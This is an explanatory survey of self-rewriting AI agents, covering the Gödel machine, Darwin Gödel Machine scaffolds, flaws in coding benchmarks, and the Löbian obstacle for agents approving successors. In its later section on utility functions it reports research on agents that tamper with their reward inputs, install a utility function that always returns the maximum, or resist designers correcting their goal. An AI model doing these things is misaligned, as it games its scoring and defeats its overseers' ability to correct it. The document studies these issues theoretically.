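# Self-Rewriting Agents from the Gödel Machine to Self-Improving Coding Agents

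## What a self-rewriting agent is, and the question about utility maximizers

A self-rewriting agent is a program that can change the code that determines its own behaviour, including the code that makes the changes. Most machine learning systems do not change how they learn. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program used feedback from its games to play better, but its learning procedure stayed as Samuel had written it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes such programs as advanced learning systems rather than "self-improving" ones.

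In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine, one that could design better machines, would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement. They let a coding agent edit itself and judged each new version by its score on programming tasks.

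### Learned core and scaffold

A present-day agent has two parts, a learned core and a scaffold. The learned core is a trained neural network, usually a large language model, whose behaviour is encoded in billions of numerical weights that nobody can read like a program. The scaffold is the ordinary code around it. Ren and colleagues write the agent at time t as a pair, A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), where θ_t is the weights and Σ_t is the scaffold. They divide the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, which sets, for example, which step runs next and which actions the agent must not take.

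A small coding agent built by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, illustrates the division between core and scaffold. It consists of a model, a prompt, a tool that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and a tool for viewing and editing files. Suppose a user reports that a date function crashes on 29 February. The scaffold adds the report to the prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request to run a command, perhaps to search for the function's name. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. After a few rounds, the model uses the edit tool to change a line. The loop ends when the model signals that it is finished or the conversation becomes too long for the model to process. Every judgement about what is wrong with the function comes from the core, while the scaffold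 determines what input the core receives and what actions it can take.

Zhang and colleagues start from nearly the same agent. It becomes self-rewriting when its task is to improve the folder of code that holds its own scaffold. For instance, it might write a third tool that runs a project's tests and save it in that folder. The next time the agent starts, the core can use this tool, though its weights haven't changed. It is hard to know in advance whether such a change will make the agent better. Zhang and colleagues point out that a testing tool tuned to one setup may confuse an agent that works with another.

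Only lasting changes count as rewriting. During a task the agent accumulates plans, notes and command outputs that affect what it does next, but an ordinary scaffold discards them when the task ends. Ren and colleagues reserve the term "self-improvement" for updates that persist into later tasks. These updates can change the weights as well as the scaffold. Changing the weights is slower, takes far more computing and is harder to undo, and Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work because of the cost.

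An agent can improve a good deal through changes to its scaffold alone. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) compares scores for the same model in different scaffolds on a standard test of bug-fixing. Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23% of the tasks in one publicly available scaffold and 33.2% in another.

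### Utility functions, written and imputed

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher meaning better. Where an action could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their numbers weighted by how probable each one is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over every outcome o that action a might bring about. For example, suppose a program must choose between two ways of dealing with a bug. Its utility function assigns 10 to "bug fixed", 0 to "nothing changed" and −20 to "software broken". A small patch has a 60% chance of fixing the bug and otherwise changes nothing, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Rewriting the whole module has a 90% chance of fixing the bug and a 10% chance of breaking the software, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and the program chooses the rewrite.

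A program that stores those three numbers, calculates 6 and 7, and picks the option with the larger value is an explicit utility maximizer, because it contains a written utility function and chooses actions by computing which has the highest expected utility. If the line that holds the −20 is changed to hold −50, the second option's value drops to 4 and the program picks the patch, although nothing else about it has changed.

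A thermostat switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. It doesn't assign numbers to outcomes or compare options, but an observer could describe it as maximizing the time the room spends near 20 degrees, and would predict its behaviour fairly well.

Any program can be described as a utility maximizer after the fact. One can write down a utility function that assigns 1 to every course of events in which the program does exactly what it did, and 0 to every other. The program maximizes that function perfectly, even if it crashes on starting. The claim that a system behaves as if it maximized something therefore rules out no behaviour unless someone specifies the function before seeing what the system does.

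The distinction matters more once a program can rewrite itself. An explicit maximizer stores its goal in a definite place, where outsiders can read it. The program can use the goal to judge a proposed rewrite and can check that its successor, the version that exists after the rewrite, still contains it. The thermostat has no stored goal to check. If a rewrite moved its switching points to 14 and 16 degrees, it would appear to have a different goal, and no part of it could detect the change.

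A language model is closer to the thermostat in this respect. The code that runs it multiplies inputs by weights and produces probabilities for the next piece of text. Its developers used written scores to train it, but those scores are in the training code, not in the code that runs the model. Training may have left something in the weights that works like a goal, which is a serious and separate question. Even if it has, the model is not an explicit utility maximizer, because no one wrote that goal down or can look it up.

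In the 2000s, Stephen Omohundro and some other writers on AI argued that systems able to improve themselves would turn themselves into explicit utility maximizers. The self-rewriting agents of 2025 and 2026 instead edit the code around a network that contains no written utility function. Has rewriting ever produced an explicit utility maximizer, or does it only produce better tools around a learned network? Would a more capable system rewrite itself into an explicit utility maximizer?

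### Three questions for each case

To answer that, we need to know the same few things about every design, starting with what the agent may rewrite. The Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can edit their scaffold, but not the model weights or the outer program that selects which version to modify next.

A self-rewriting agent also has an acceptance test, the rule that decides whether to keep a proposed rewrite. The test can rely on a proof or a measured score. Programming tasks are a natural source of scores because editing one's own scaffold is also a programming task. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks should also be better at modifying itself. That assumption could fail, since an agent might get better at small repairs but no better at redesigning an agent.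 Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, caution that repeated optimization does not by itself establish recursive improvement, in which gains make the system better at producing further gains.

The remaining question is where the goal is, and whether the agent can change it. The goal may be a formula inside the agent, a benchmark that a separate program applies from outside, or an English sentence in the prompt. The last case is easy to misread. The scaffold computes no expected utilities from the sentence, even though it is written down and the agent may be free to edit it. The core takes it in as text, like the rest of the prompt. Whether the agent can change its goal also matters for safety, because an agent that can alter its own scoring rule can raise its score without getting better at anything.

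### The two benchmarks

Two sets of programming tasks recur in the experiments of 2025 and 2026. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, each built from a real problem report and the human fix that resolved it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. An automatic grader then runs tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, as well as tests that already passed and should still pass. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

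To assemble the set, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older collection, SWE-bench, with three reviewers per task, and remove the unclear or unfair ones. The remaining tasks are mostly small. According to Brand and Denain, the reviewers judged that an experienced engineer would need less than fifteen minutes for 39% of them and between fifteen minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

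Polyglot covers more languages and requires less searching through large projects. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, it uses 225 of the hardest exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. A model that fails an exercise sees the test results and gets a second try, and the public leaderboard counts successes after that second try. Zhang and colleagues allow one try and never show the test results, so the same agent would score lower in their tests than on the leaderboard. The leaderboard is also dated. The copy kept by Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, has GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, in first place with 88.0%.

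SWE-bench Verified has more serious problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same, partly because of faulty tests. The company audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That means at least 16% of the whole set is faulty; Brand and Denain had estimated 5 to 10% eight months earlier. In one faulty task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

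The other problem was memorization, because the tasks and their solutions are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had one model question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini needed only the task's identifier. A higher score might therefore mean only that a model had seen more of the answers.

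OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark with a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, but five months later it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were also broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no one should publish a leaderboard without a record of such audits. A repair that passes the grader is also not always usable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of the Python projects to review AI-written repairs that the grader had passed, and reported that many would not have been merged.

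Scores also depend on the testing setup. In February 2026 the research institute Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits, the caps on how much text a model may process. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that performance then improved significantly. To compare models fairly, SWE-bench runs them all in the same minimal scaffold, whereas an experiment on self-rewriting keeps the model fixed and changes the scaffold. Faulty tests and memorized answers then affect the first and last versions of the agent alike, so the difference between their scores provides information that neither score provides alone. Comparing two versions within one experiment is therefore reasonable, but it makes very little sense to compare either with another laboratory's headline score.

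Even within one experiment, the flaws do not cancel out completely. A rewrite could raise the score by helping the model recall a repair from its training data, or by suiting the quirks of these particular tests. The score alone is not enough to tell these gains from better engineering.

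## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

Benchmarks can compare two versions of a coding agent because each task is short and the agent can attempt it many times. An agent that has to collect rewards over its whole life can't compare two ways of behaving like this, because testing one to the end uses up its life. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed replacing the test with a proof. A program that can reason about programs may be able to prove, before it changes anything, that new code will collect more reward than the old code, and checking a finished proof takes little time.

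The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. Nobody has built a complete one, despite later attempts, so the claims about it rest on theorems and arguments rather than experiments.

### The solver and the proof searcher

A Gödel machine runs on a computer that operates in steps numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on up to a last step T, which may be unknown. The entire contents of the computer's memory form one string of bits (s). This string includes the software (p), the current time, the latest input from outside (x) and the current output (y). In a robot, x might come from a camera and y might drive the motors.

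At the start, p contains two programs that run side by side. The problem solver, e, interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for a better p by storing a candidate program in a variable called `switchprog` and trying to prove that running it would be an improvement. The candidate can overwrite the solver, the searcher or both. Until the searcher finds a proof, the solver controls the machine's behavior, but with less computing time because the searcher uses some of it.

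What counts as an improvement depends on the utility function. Schmidhuber's standard choice is

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Env is the state of the environment, and r(time) is the reward, a number that reaches the machine as an input at the current step. The sum covers all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. E_μ is the expected value of that sum, given the memory contents s and the environment Env. The probabilities come from μ, a distribution that describes how the environment reacts to the machine's outputs. The machine does not need an exact description of μ; its designers supply a set M of distributions that includes μ. If a machine with two steps left is certain to receive a reward of 3 at one of them and has a 50% chance of a reward of 10 at the other, u is 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.

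Designers can use a different formula for u, such as one based on the worst case or the reward per unit of time. The formula can also penalize computation, in which case every step of the proof search lowers u.

### Axioms and proof instructions

p contains a list of axioms from which proofs start. Hardware axioms describe how each step of the computer changes its memory. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the instruction pointer, which marks the next instruction, goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere. Reward axioms fix the value of inputs and the cost of instructions and outputs. In his example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits both equal 1. Environment axioms contain whatever the designers know about the outside world, which may be a complete description or very little, perhaps only that its reactions follow some computable pattern.

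The Gödel machine's initial-state axioms give its starting memory bit by bit, including the software p, and its utility axioms contain the formula for the utility function u. The standard axioms of arithmetic, probability and string manipulation let the machine calculate with these.

The axioms that describe p are themselves part of p. The machine can reconstruct its own description in the same way that a program can include a routine that prints the whole program, so p doesn't need to contain an endless series of nested copies of itself.

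The searcher produces proofs by running small programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A technique can read any part of memory, but it can change the stored proof or propose a rewrite only through six instructions.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| get-axiom(n) | Adds the nth axiom to the proof |
| apply-rule(k, m, n) | Applies the kth rule of inference to the mth and nth theorems and adds the result |
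| delete-theorem(m) | Removes the mth theorem to free memory |
| set-switchprog(m, n) | Copies bits m to n of the technique's scratch space into `switchprog` |
| state2theorem(m, n) | Reads bits m to n of memory and adds the theorem that they had those values at that time |
| check() | Tests whether the last theorem justifies the rewrite and, if so, runs it |

A typical rule of inference takes "A" and "if A then B" and adds "B". The six instructions can add only statements supported by the axioms or by direct observation, so the machine does not need a separate procedure to check its proofs.

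The instruction state2theorem is unusual for a logical system because it turns an observation into a theorem. It lets the machine reason from its inputs, and it saves work when running a program is quicker than deducing its output. Because reading memory takes time, if a technique calls the instruction at step 7,770,000, the theorem might describe the contents at step 7,775,555. If the bits could change during the reading, the instruction adds no theorem.

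### The target theorem

The check() instruction looks for a statement of one particular form, the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The variable `switchbit` is a single bit that starts at 0. The machine hands control to `switchprog` if the bit is 1 and carries on with p if it is 0. The symbol t₁ stands for a step in the near future, and s(t₁) and Env(t₁) are the memory and the environment at that step. The sign ⊕ means "with this one bit set to the value given". The two sides of the inequality therefore differ only in that bit. The inequality means that expected future reward is higher if the machine switches at t₁ than if it does not.

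When check() finds a theorem of this form at the end of the proof, it works out whether there is still time to act before t₁. If there is, it sets `switchbit` to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to `switchprog`. The machine has no other way to set the bit or start `switchprog`. Once running, `switchprog` may overwrite everything in memory, including the axioms, the searcher and check() itself, except the parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the input x.

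### Why an accepted rewrite beats waiting

Comparing one candidate with the current program seems short-sighted because a better candidate might turn up an hour later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine would earn 50 if it never rewrote itself. Candidate B would earn 60, but it deletes the searcher. Another hour of searching would reduce the machine's earnings by 1 but let it find and prove candidate C, which earns 90. A greedy rule would take B because 60 is more than 50.

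The Gödel machine would not switch to B. A `switchbit` of 0 means that p continues with its searcher still running, not that p stays unchanged forever, and p would go on to find C and switch to it. The right-hand side of the target theorem is therefore 90 − 1 = 89. Since 60 is not greater than 89, true axioms cannot prove the theorem, and the machine keeps searching.

This argument is the whole proof of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, which states that, given a formal utility function and consistent axioms, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The value of not switching already includes every later rewrite the searcher might find, so a rewrite must have higher utility than waiting for any of them. The left-hand side also includes later rewrites. If B kept the searcher, its value would include the later move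 to C. Schmidhuber concludes that the design needs no separate levels for improving the improver, improving that improvement and so on, because u counts all future reward, however many rewrites happen in between.

A rewrite is "globally optimal" only in a narrow sense. The theorem compares it with what this particular searcher would find in the remaining time, so the comparison excludes far better programs that the searcher would never reach. The theorem also takes the utility function as given, whether or not it is a good one.

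Consistent axioms never prove both a statement and its negation. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, so a machine using them could accept any rewrite. But consistent axioms can still be false. If they describe a processor that never makes errors, and the real one sometimes does, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyse a closely related design and rely on the stronger condition of soundness, which means that whatever the system proves is true. For unreliable hardware, Schmidhuber sketches a version of the machine in which statements hold only with a stated probability.

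### A proof that skips the calculation

The machine can prove the target theorem without calculating either side of it. For instance, Schmidhuber describes a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. An example with invented numbers shows how such a proof could go.

Suppose a Gödel machine has to find the prime factors of a large number. It receives a single reward of 1/t, where t is the step at which it finishes. In each round of its main loop, the solver tries one divisor and the searcher advances by one operation. Both rely on an arithmetic subroutine that takes 200 steps per round. The searcher has a candidate rewrite that does the same arithmetic in 100 steps and would take 5,000 steps to install. The axioms imply that the machine will eventually finish, that at least a million rounds must pass before it can finish the task or complete any other rewrite, and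 that nothing in the loop depends on the clock.

The new code would go through the same rounds in the same order, with the same results. Installing it takes 5,000 steps, but it saves 100 steps in every round, for a net saving of at least 100 × 1,000,000 − 5,000 = 99,995,000 steps. If the old code would have finished at step t, the new code finishes at step t − 99,995,000 or earlier, and 1/(t − 99,995,000) is larger than 1/t. This holds even if the old code would have found a better rewrite on the way, because the new code would find the same rewrite sooner. The comparison doesn't require knowing t, and the machine never computes either utility.

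If the axioms left open whether the machine would ever finish, both utilities might be zero, and the searcher could not prove the strict inequality that switching is better. Schmidhuber therefore offers a relaxed target theorem with ≥ instead of >, under which the machine accepts any rewrite it can prove is no worse than not switching. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm and shops that close at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is at least as good as continuing to think. In general, he expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones.

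### If no proof turns up

The global optimality theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. A machine that searches until step T without finding a proof still satisfies the theorem. Its lifetime performance is then that of the initial solver, minus any loss from the computation spent searching.

The machine may fail to find a proof for several reasons. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the usefulness of a rewrite may be one of them. A proof may exist but be too long for the machine's memory or lifetime. Designers may also lack suitable axioms. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that proofs of higher utility are hard to obtain for learning systems evaluated through noisy observations. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026)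 proves more generally that no automatic test that always halts can accept every improvement and nothing else.

A particularly serious objection comes from Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what that program computes. Schmidhuber concedes that on an extreme reading only trivial improvements might be provable. He replies that the theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. This reply seems right, since undecidability in general does not prevent a proof in a particular case, as the factoring example shows. But the reply gives no reason to expect that the machine will be able to prove large and interesting improvements.

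The target theorem also creates a difficulty that Fallenstein and Soares identified. The machine must prove that switching is strictly better than keeping its current program, which could still accept later proofs. But the machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. It therefore cannot rule out that the searcher will later find a "proof" that uses a contradiction in the axioms to install the best possible program, so it cannot prove that any candidate is strictly better than waiting. The comparison with waiting makes accepted rewrites globally optimal, but it also makes them harder to accept. A pure speed-up like the one in the factoring example may escape the problem, because the faster code would find the same faulty proof sooner. Larger redesigns cannot escape it this way, and they also face what Fallenstein and Soares call the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty of trusting a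 successor that reasons from the same axioms.

Schmidhuber's general answer is that if a rewrite's usefulness can't be proved, "humans cannot do much either". This is hard to accept, because programmers adopt unproved improvements every day when the new version does better in tests, and they are usually right to. A Gödel machine would have to reject all of these improvements unless its axioms allowed it to infer usefulness from test results.

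### The proof search and its hidden constant

Even when a proof exists, the searcher has to find it. Listing all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof being sought. Schmidhuber's initial searcher instead goes through proof techniques, which are programs that print proofs, because a short program can print a long proof.

The searcher assigns each technique w a probability P(w). In a language with K possible instructions, a technique of l instructions might get K^(−l), so shorter techniques are more probable. The search runs in phases i = 1, 2, 3, …. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^(−i) for at most 2^i × P(w) steps, erasing each technique's scratch work before starting the next. Each phase has about twice as much time as the last, divided among the techniques in proportion to their probabilities.

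Suppose a technique has probability 1/8 and needs 40 steps to produce a proof. In phase 8 it gets 256/8 = 32 steps, which is too few. In phase 9 it gets 64 and succeeds. All nine phases together take at most 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,022 steps, not counting the short time spent erasing scratch work. Finding the proof therefore takes up to about 25 times as many steps as producing it.

If the right technique needs f(k) steps for a problem of difficulty k, the whole search needs at most a small constant times f(k)/P(w) steps. Because 1/P(w) does not grow with k, the search is as fast as the best technique in O() notation, which leaves out constant factors. The omitted factor can be enormous. For a technique of only 20 instructions in a language with 32 possible instructions, P(w) is 32^(−20) = 2^(−100), so the factor is about 10^30. A proof that the right technique could produce in one second would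 take the searcher around 10^30 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10^18 seconds.

Schmidhuber recognized this problem in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, where he wrote that constants beyond 2^500 in earlier search methods "do not even make sense within this universe". The Gödel machine can escape the constant because its searcher is part of p, so the machine can replace it with a faster one. But the machine has to find the first proof with the original searcher, so the constant still applies to that search. Schmidhuber ends his Gödel machine paper by asking which useful theorems designers should add as axioms so that the machine does not have to prove them from scratch, a choice on which a practical machine would depend heavily.

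### Two designs with fixed provers

The ability to replace the searcher also separates the Gödel machine from two earlier designs by Marcus Hutter, who worked in Schmidhuber's laboratory. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a program that starts from a known but possibly slow method for solving a problem. The program spends 10% of its time listing proofs in a fixed order, looking for other programs that provably give the same answers within a provable time limit. It spends another 10% computing those limits and the remaining 80% running whichever program has the lowest limit so far.

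The total time is at most five times the limit of the best such program, plus a constant multiple of the time needed to compute that limit, plus a further constant. If there were a provably correct way to multiply n × n matrices in about n² log n steps, Hutter's program would come within a factor of five of it for large enough matrices, even if nobody had discovered the method. The added constant makes the program impractical. It doubles with every extra bit in the proof, so for a proof of 1,000 bits it exceeds 10^300 steps.

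Hutter's other design, AIXI(t,l), is based on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* presents AIXI(t,l) as a version that a computer could run in principle. Before acting, AIXI(t,l) generates every possible string of a fixed length and keeps those that prove that some program never overestimates its own expected reward. It discards programs longer than l bits. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs for at most t steps and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps, and the set-up time grows exponentially with the length of the proofs.

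Neither design can alter its own prover, so neither can remove this overhead. A Gödel machine could use AIXI(t,l) as its initial solver and then replace it. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly. AIXI(t,l) would first complete its vast set-up and receive no reward until it finished. With suitable axioms, a Gödel machine could find a short proof that it should break off the set-up and start pressing the lever.

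### Where the goal comes from and when it can change

*Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) calls the utility function "user-defined". People write it into the axioms before the machine starts, and the same architecture can use very different utility functions. The original paper's examples include a program whose reward is 1 divided by the length of the best route it finds through a network, and a robot that gets more reward the longer it keeps itself supplied with petrol.

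Because the formula for u is part of p, a rewrite can change it. The target theorem also applies to that rewrite, and it compares both options using the present u. Schmidhuber considers a "bogus" utility function that predicts large rewards without justification. Suppose the new formula always returned a million. A machine with that formula would have no reason to earn real rewards, so it would score lower under the present formula, and the target theorem would be false. A rewrite could pass if it replaced the formula with an equivalent one that takes fewer steps to evaluate.

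*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out what this protection depends on. What it calls a hedonistic agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have by then. The paper proves that such an agent does best by installing a function that always returns the maximum. In its example, a chess program discovers an interface bug that lets it install such a function, so it no longer needs to win. An ignorant agent uses its present function but doesn't consider that a modification will change its later behaviour, so it is indifferent between modifications and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent predicts its later behaviour correctly and scores it with its present function, and the paper proves that it makes only harmless modifications. The target theorem has both of these features. Hibbard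 reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) and noted that it agrees with Schmidhuber's.

The protection has limits. The machine can rewrite the memory that holds its axioms, so only the acceptance test protects them, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Everitt and colleagues' result also covers only changes to the utility function, not to its inputs. A realistic chess program would not change its utility function, but it might tamper with the chessboard software to receive rewards without winning. The same could happen with Schmidhuber's standard formula, which adds up all the reward inputs the machine receives. The machine cannot write to x directly, but its outputs may influence what the environment sends. A realistic agent would also resist its designers' attempts to correct the formula if they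 had chosen the wrong one.

The Gödel machine starts as an explicit utility maximizer because people built it that way. Strictly, it maximizes utility only when deciding whether to rewrite itself. Its everyday actions come from the solver, which may be an ordinary learning algorithm that never uses u. The machine also proves which of two utilities is larger, whereas a simpler maximizer would calculate both.

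The design does not require a Gödel machine to remain an explicit utility maximizer. Schmidhuber expects that in many cases the machine would keep its proof searcher and only speed up parts of it. But in some environments the most rewarding policy is to repeat one action forever as fast as possible, and the machine may then delete most of its software, including the searcher. In *2006* (2007), a survey of the history and future of AI, he describes every rewrite as optimal by the utility function, "even those rewrites that destroy the proof searcher". If the machine also deleted its axioms, the rewrite that maximized u would leave only a short loop that presses a lever, which is simpler than a thermostat and has no written utility function and no comparison of options.

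## Formal agents that must judge their own successors

A Gödel machine that keeps its proof searcher will go on accepting rewrites after the first one. Before it installs a new version of itself, it therefore has to reach some conclusion about later rewrites that nobody has found yet and that the new version will accept based on its own proofs. Fallenstein and Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, studied this problem in a simpler agent, for which they could write out the whole argument for accepting a successor. One step of that argument fails because of Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955.

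### An agent that acts only on a proof

The agent makes one observation, o, and then takes one action, a. The action includes both what the agent does outwardly, such as moving a robot arm, and the program it will run afterwards, so rewriting its code and leaving it alone are both ordinary actions. A function EU(o, a), with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of each action. The agent stores a definition of EU in the language of set theory and proves statements about EU without ever calculating it.

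The agent also has a fallback policy, which fixes a default action for every observation, perhaps "do nothing". A component called the suggester looks for something better. Nobody has to trust the suggester, because it must deliver a formal proof with every suggestion. The proof has to establish, in some fixed theory T, that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise, it takes the fallback action. Fallenstein and Soares call this a suggester-verifier agent. The theory T might be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. As long as everything T proves is true, the agent never does worse than its fallback.

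Now suppose the suggester proposes to install a successor that has a cleverer suggester but the same verifier and the same theory. To justify this, the agent would have to prove three things:

1. The value of installing the successor is the average value of what the successor will do, weighted by the probability of each observation it might make.
2. If the successor only ever took its own fallback action, the result would be at least as good as the present fallback.
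3. Whatever the successor observes, its action will be at least as good as its fallback.

Steps 1 and 2 concern the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that T can prove them. For step 3, T can prove from the successor's code that the successor either takes its fallback action or takes an action for which it has a valid proof in T. The argument still requires inferring "this action is at least as good" from "T proves that this action is at least as good".

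If the agent had the successor's proof in front of it, it could simply check it. But the successor will find its proofs later, in response to observations that it has not yet made. The agent needs a general rule. With □φ standing for "T proves φ" and ⊢ for "proves", the rule is

T ⊢ (□φ → φ), for every statement φ

A designer relies on the same rule when trusting the original agent. MIRI's researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Its aim is to establish that a successor is trustworthy without predicting what the successor will do, since an agent that could predict every move of a cleverer successor would not need it.

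### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem says that if a theory can prove "if this theory proves φ, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. In symbols:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

If a theory T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ", then T proves φ. This holds for every theory that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, including ZFC. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true, which contradicts the new axiom. But "T does not prove φ" is equivalent to "T with 'not φ' added is consistent". The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" to T leads to a contradiction,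 T proves φ.

A theory T can therefore prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. If T contained this rule for every φ, it would prove "0 = 1". In an example from Fallenstein and Soares that is closer to the agent's own decisions, T would also prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make that fallback the worst of all possible policies.

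An agent that uses a consistent theory cannot use the general rule, so its argument for the successor stops at step 3. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, whose design repeats from one version to the next. The obstacle prevents the agent from approving even some successors that any designer would call safe. The agent can still approve a successor whose actions it can work out in advance, or one that provably does the same things faster.

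### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares use an example with a button to show how the contradiction would matter in practice if we gave the agent the rule anyway. The agent's goal is that someone eventually presses the button, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press it or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step.

Pressing the button has utility 1 and is the fallback action. Waiting has the same utility as whatever the agent does at the next step. The agent will then either press the button or have a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. If it trusts that future proof, the utility is 1 in both cases. The agent has now proved that waiting is at least as good as pressing, so it may wait. The same proof is valid at every later step, so the agent can wait forever and never press the button.

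Unlike the Löbian obstacle, which comes from too little trust in a successor's reasoning, the procrastination paradox comes from too much. An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button, as it should. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that any solution to the obstacle must also avoid the paradox. They doubt that the paradox is limited to formal proofs, because the informal argument for waiting requires only enough trust in the next version's reasoning. A system by Paul Christiano and others used probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the obstacle, but it turned out to have the paradox in nearly the same form.

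### Chains of theories

Since the agent and its successor cannot share a theory, one repair is to give the successor a weaker one. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be ZFC plus the rule that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ be T₁ plus the rule that whatever T₁ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains exactly the rule that step 3 requires. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way. Starting from a higher number allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many, and each version reasons from weaker axioms than the one before. Fallenstein and Soares do not regard this as a satisfactory solution.

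A more promising result of Fallenstein's reverses the numbering. There is an infinite sequence of theories, all of which prove only true statements, in which each Tₙ can prove that anything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, provided it has a certain form. Because the numbers go up, the sequence never runs out, and an agent can justify rewrites indefinitely. The statements must have the form "for every number ℓ, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case, as in "for every ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ". This excludes "someone will press the button eventually", the statement that led the agent to procrastinate, because no finite wait could refute it.

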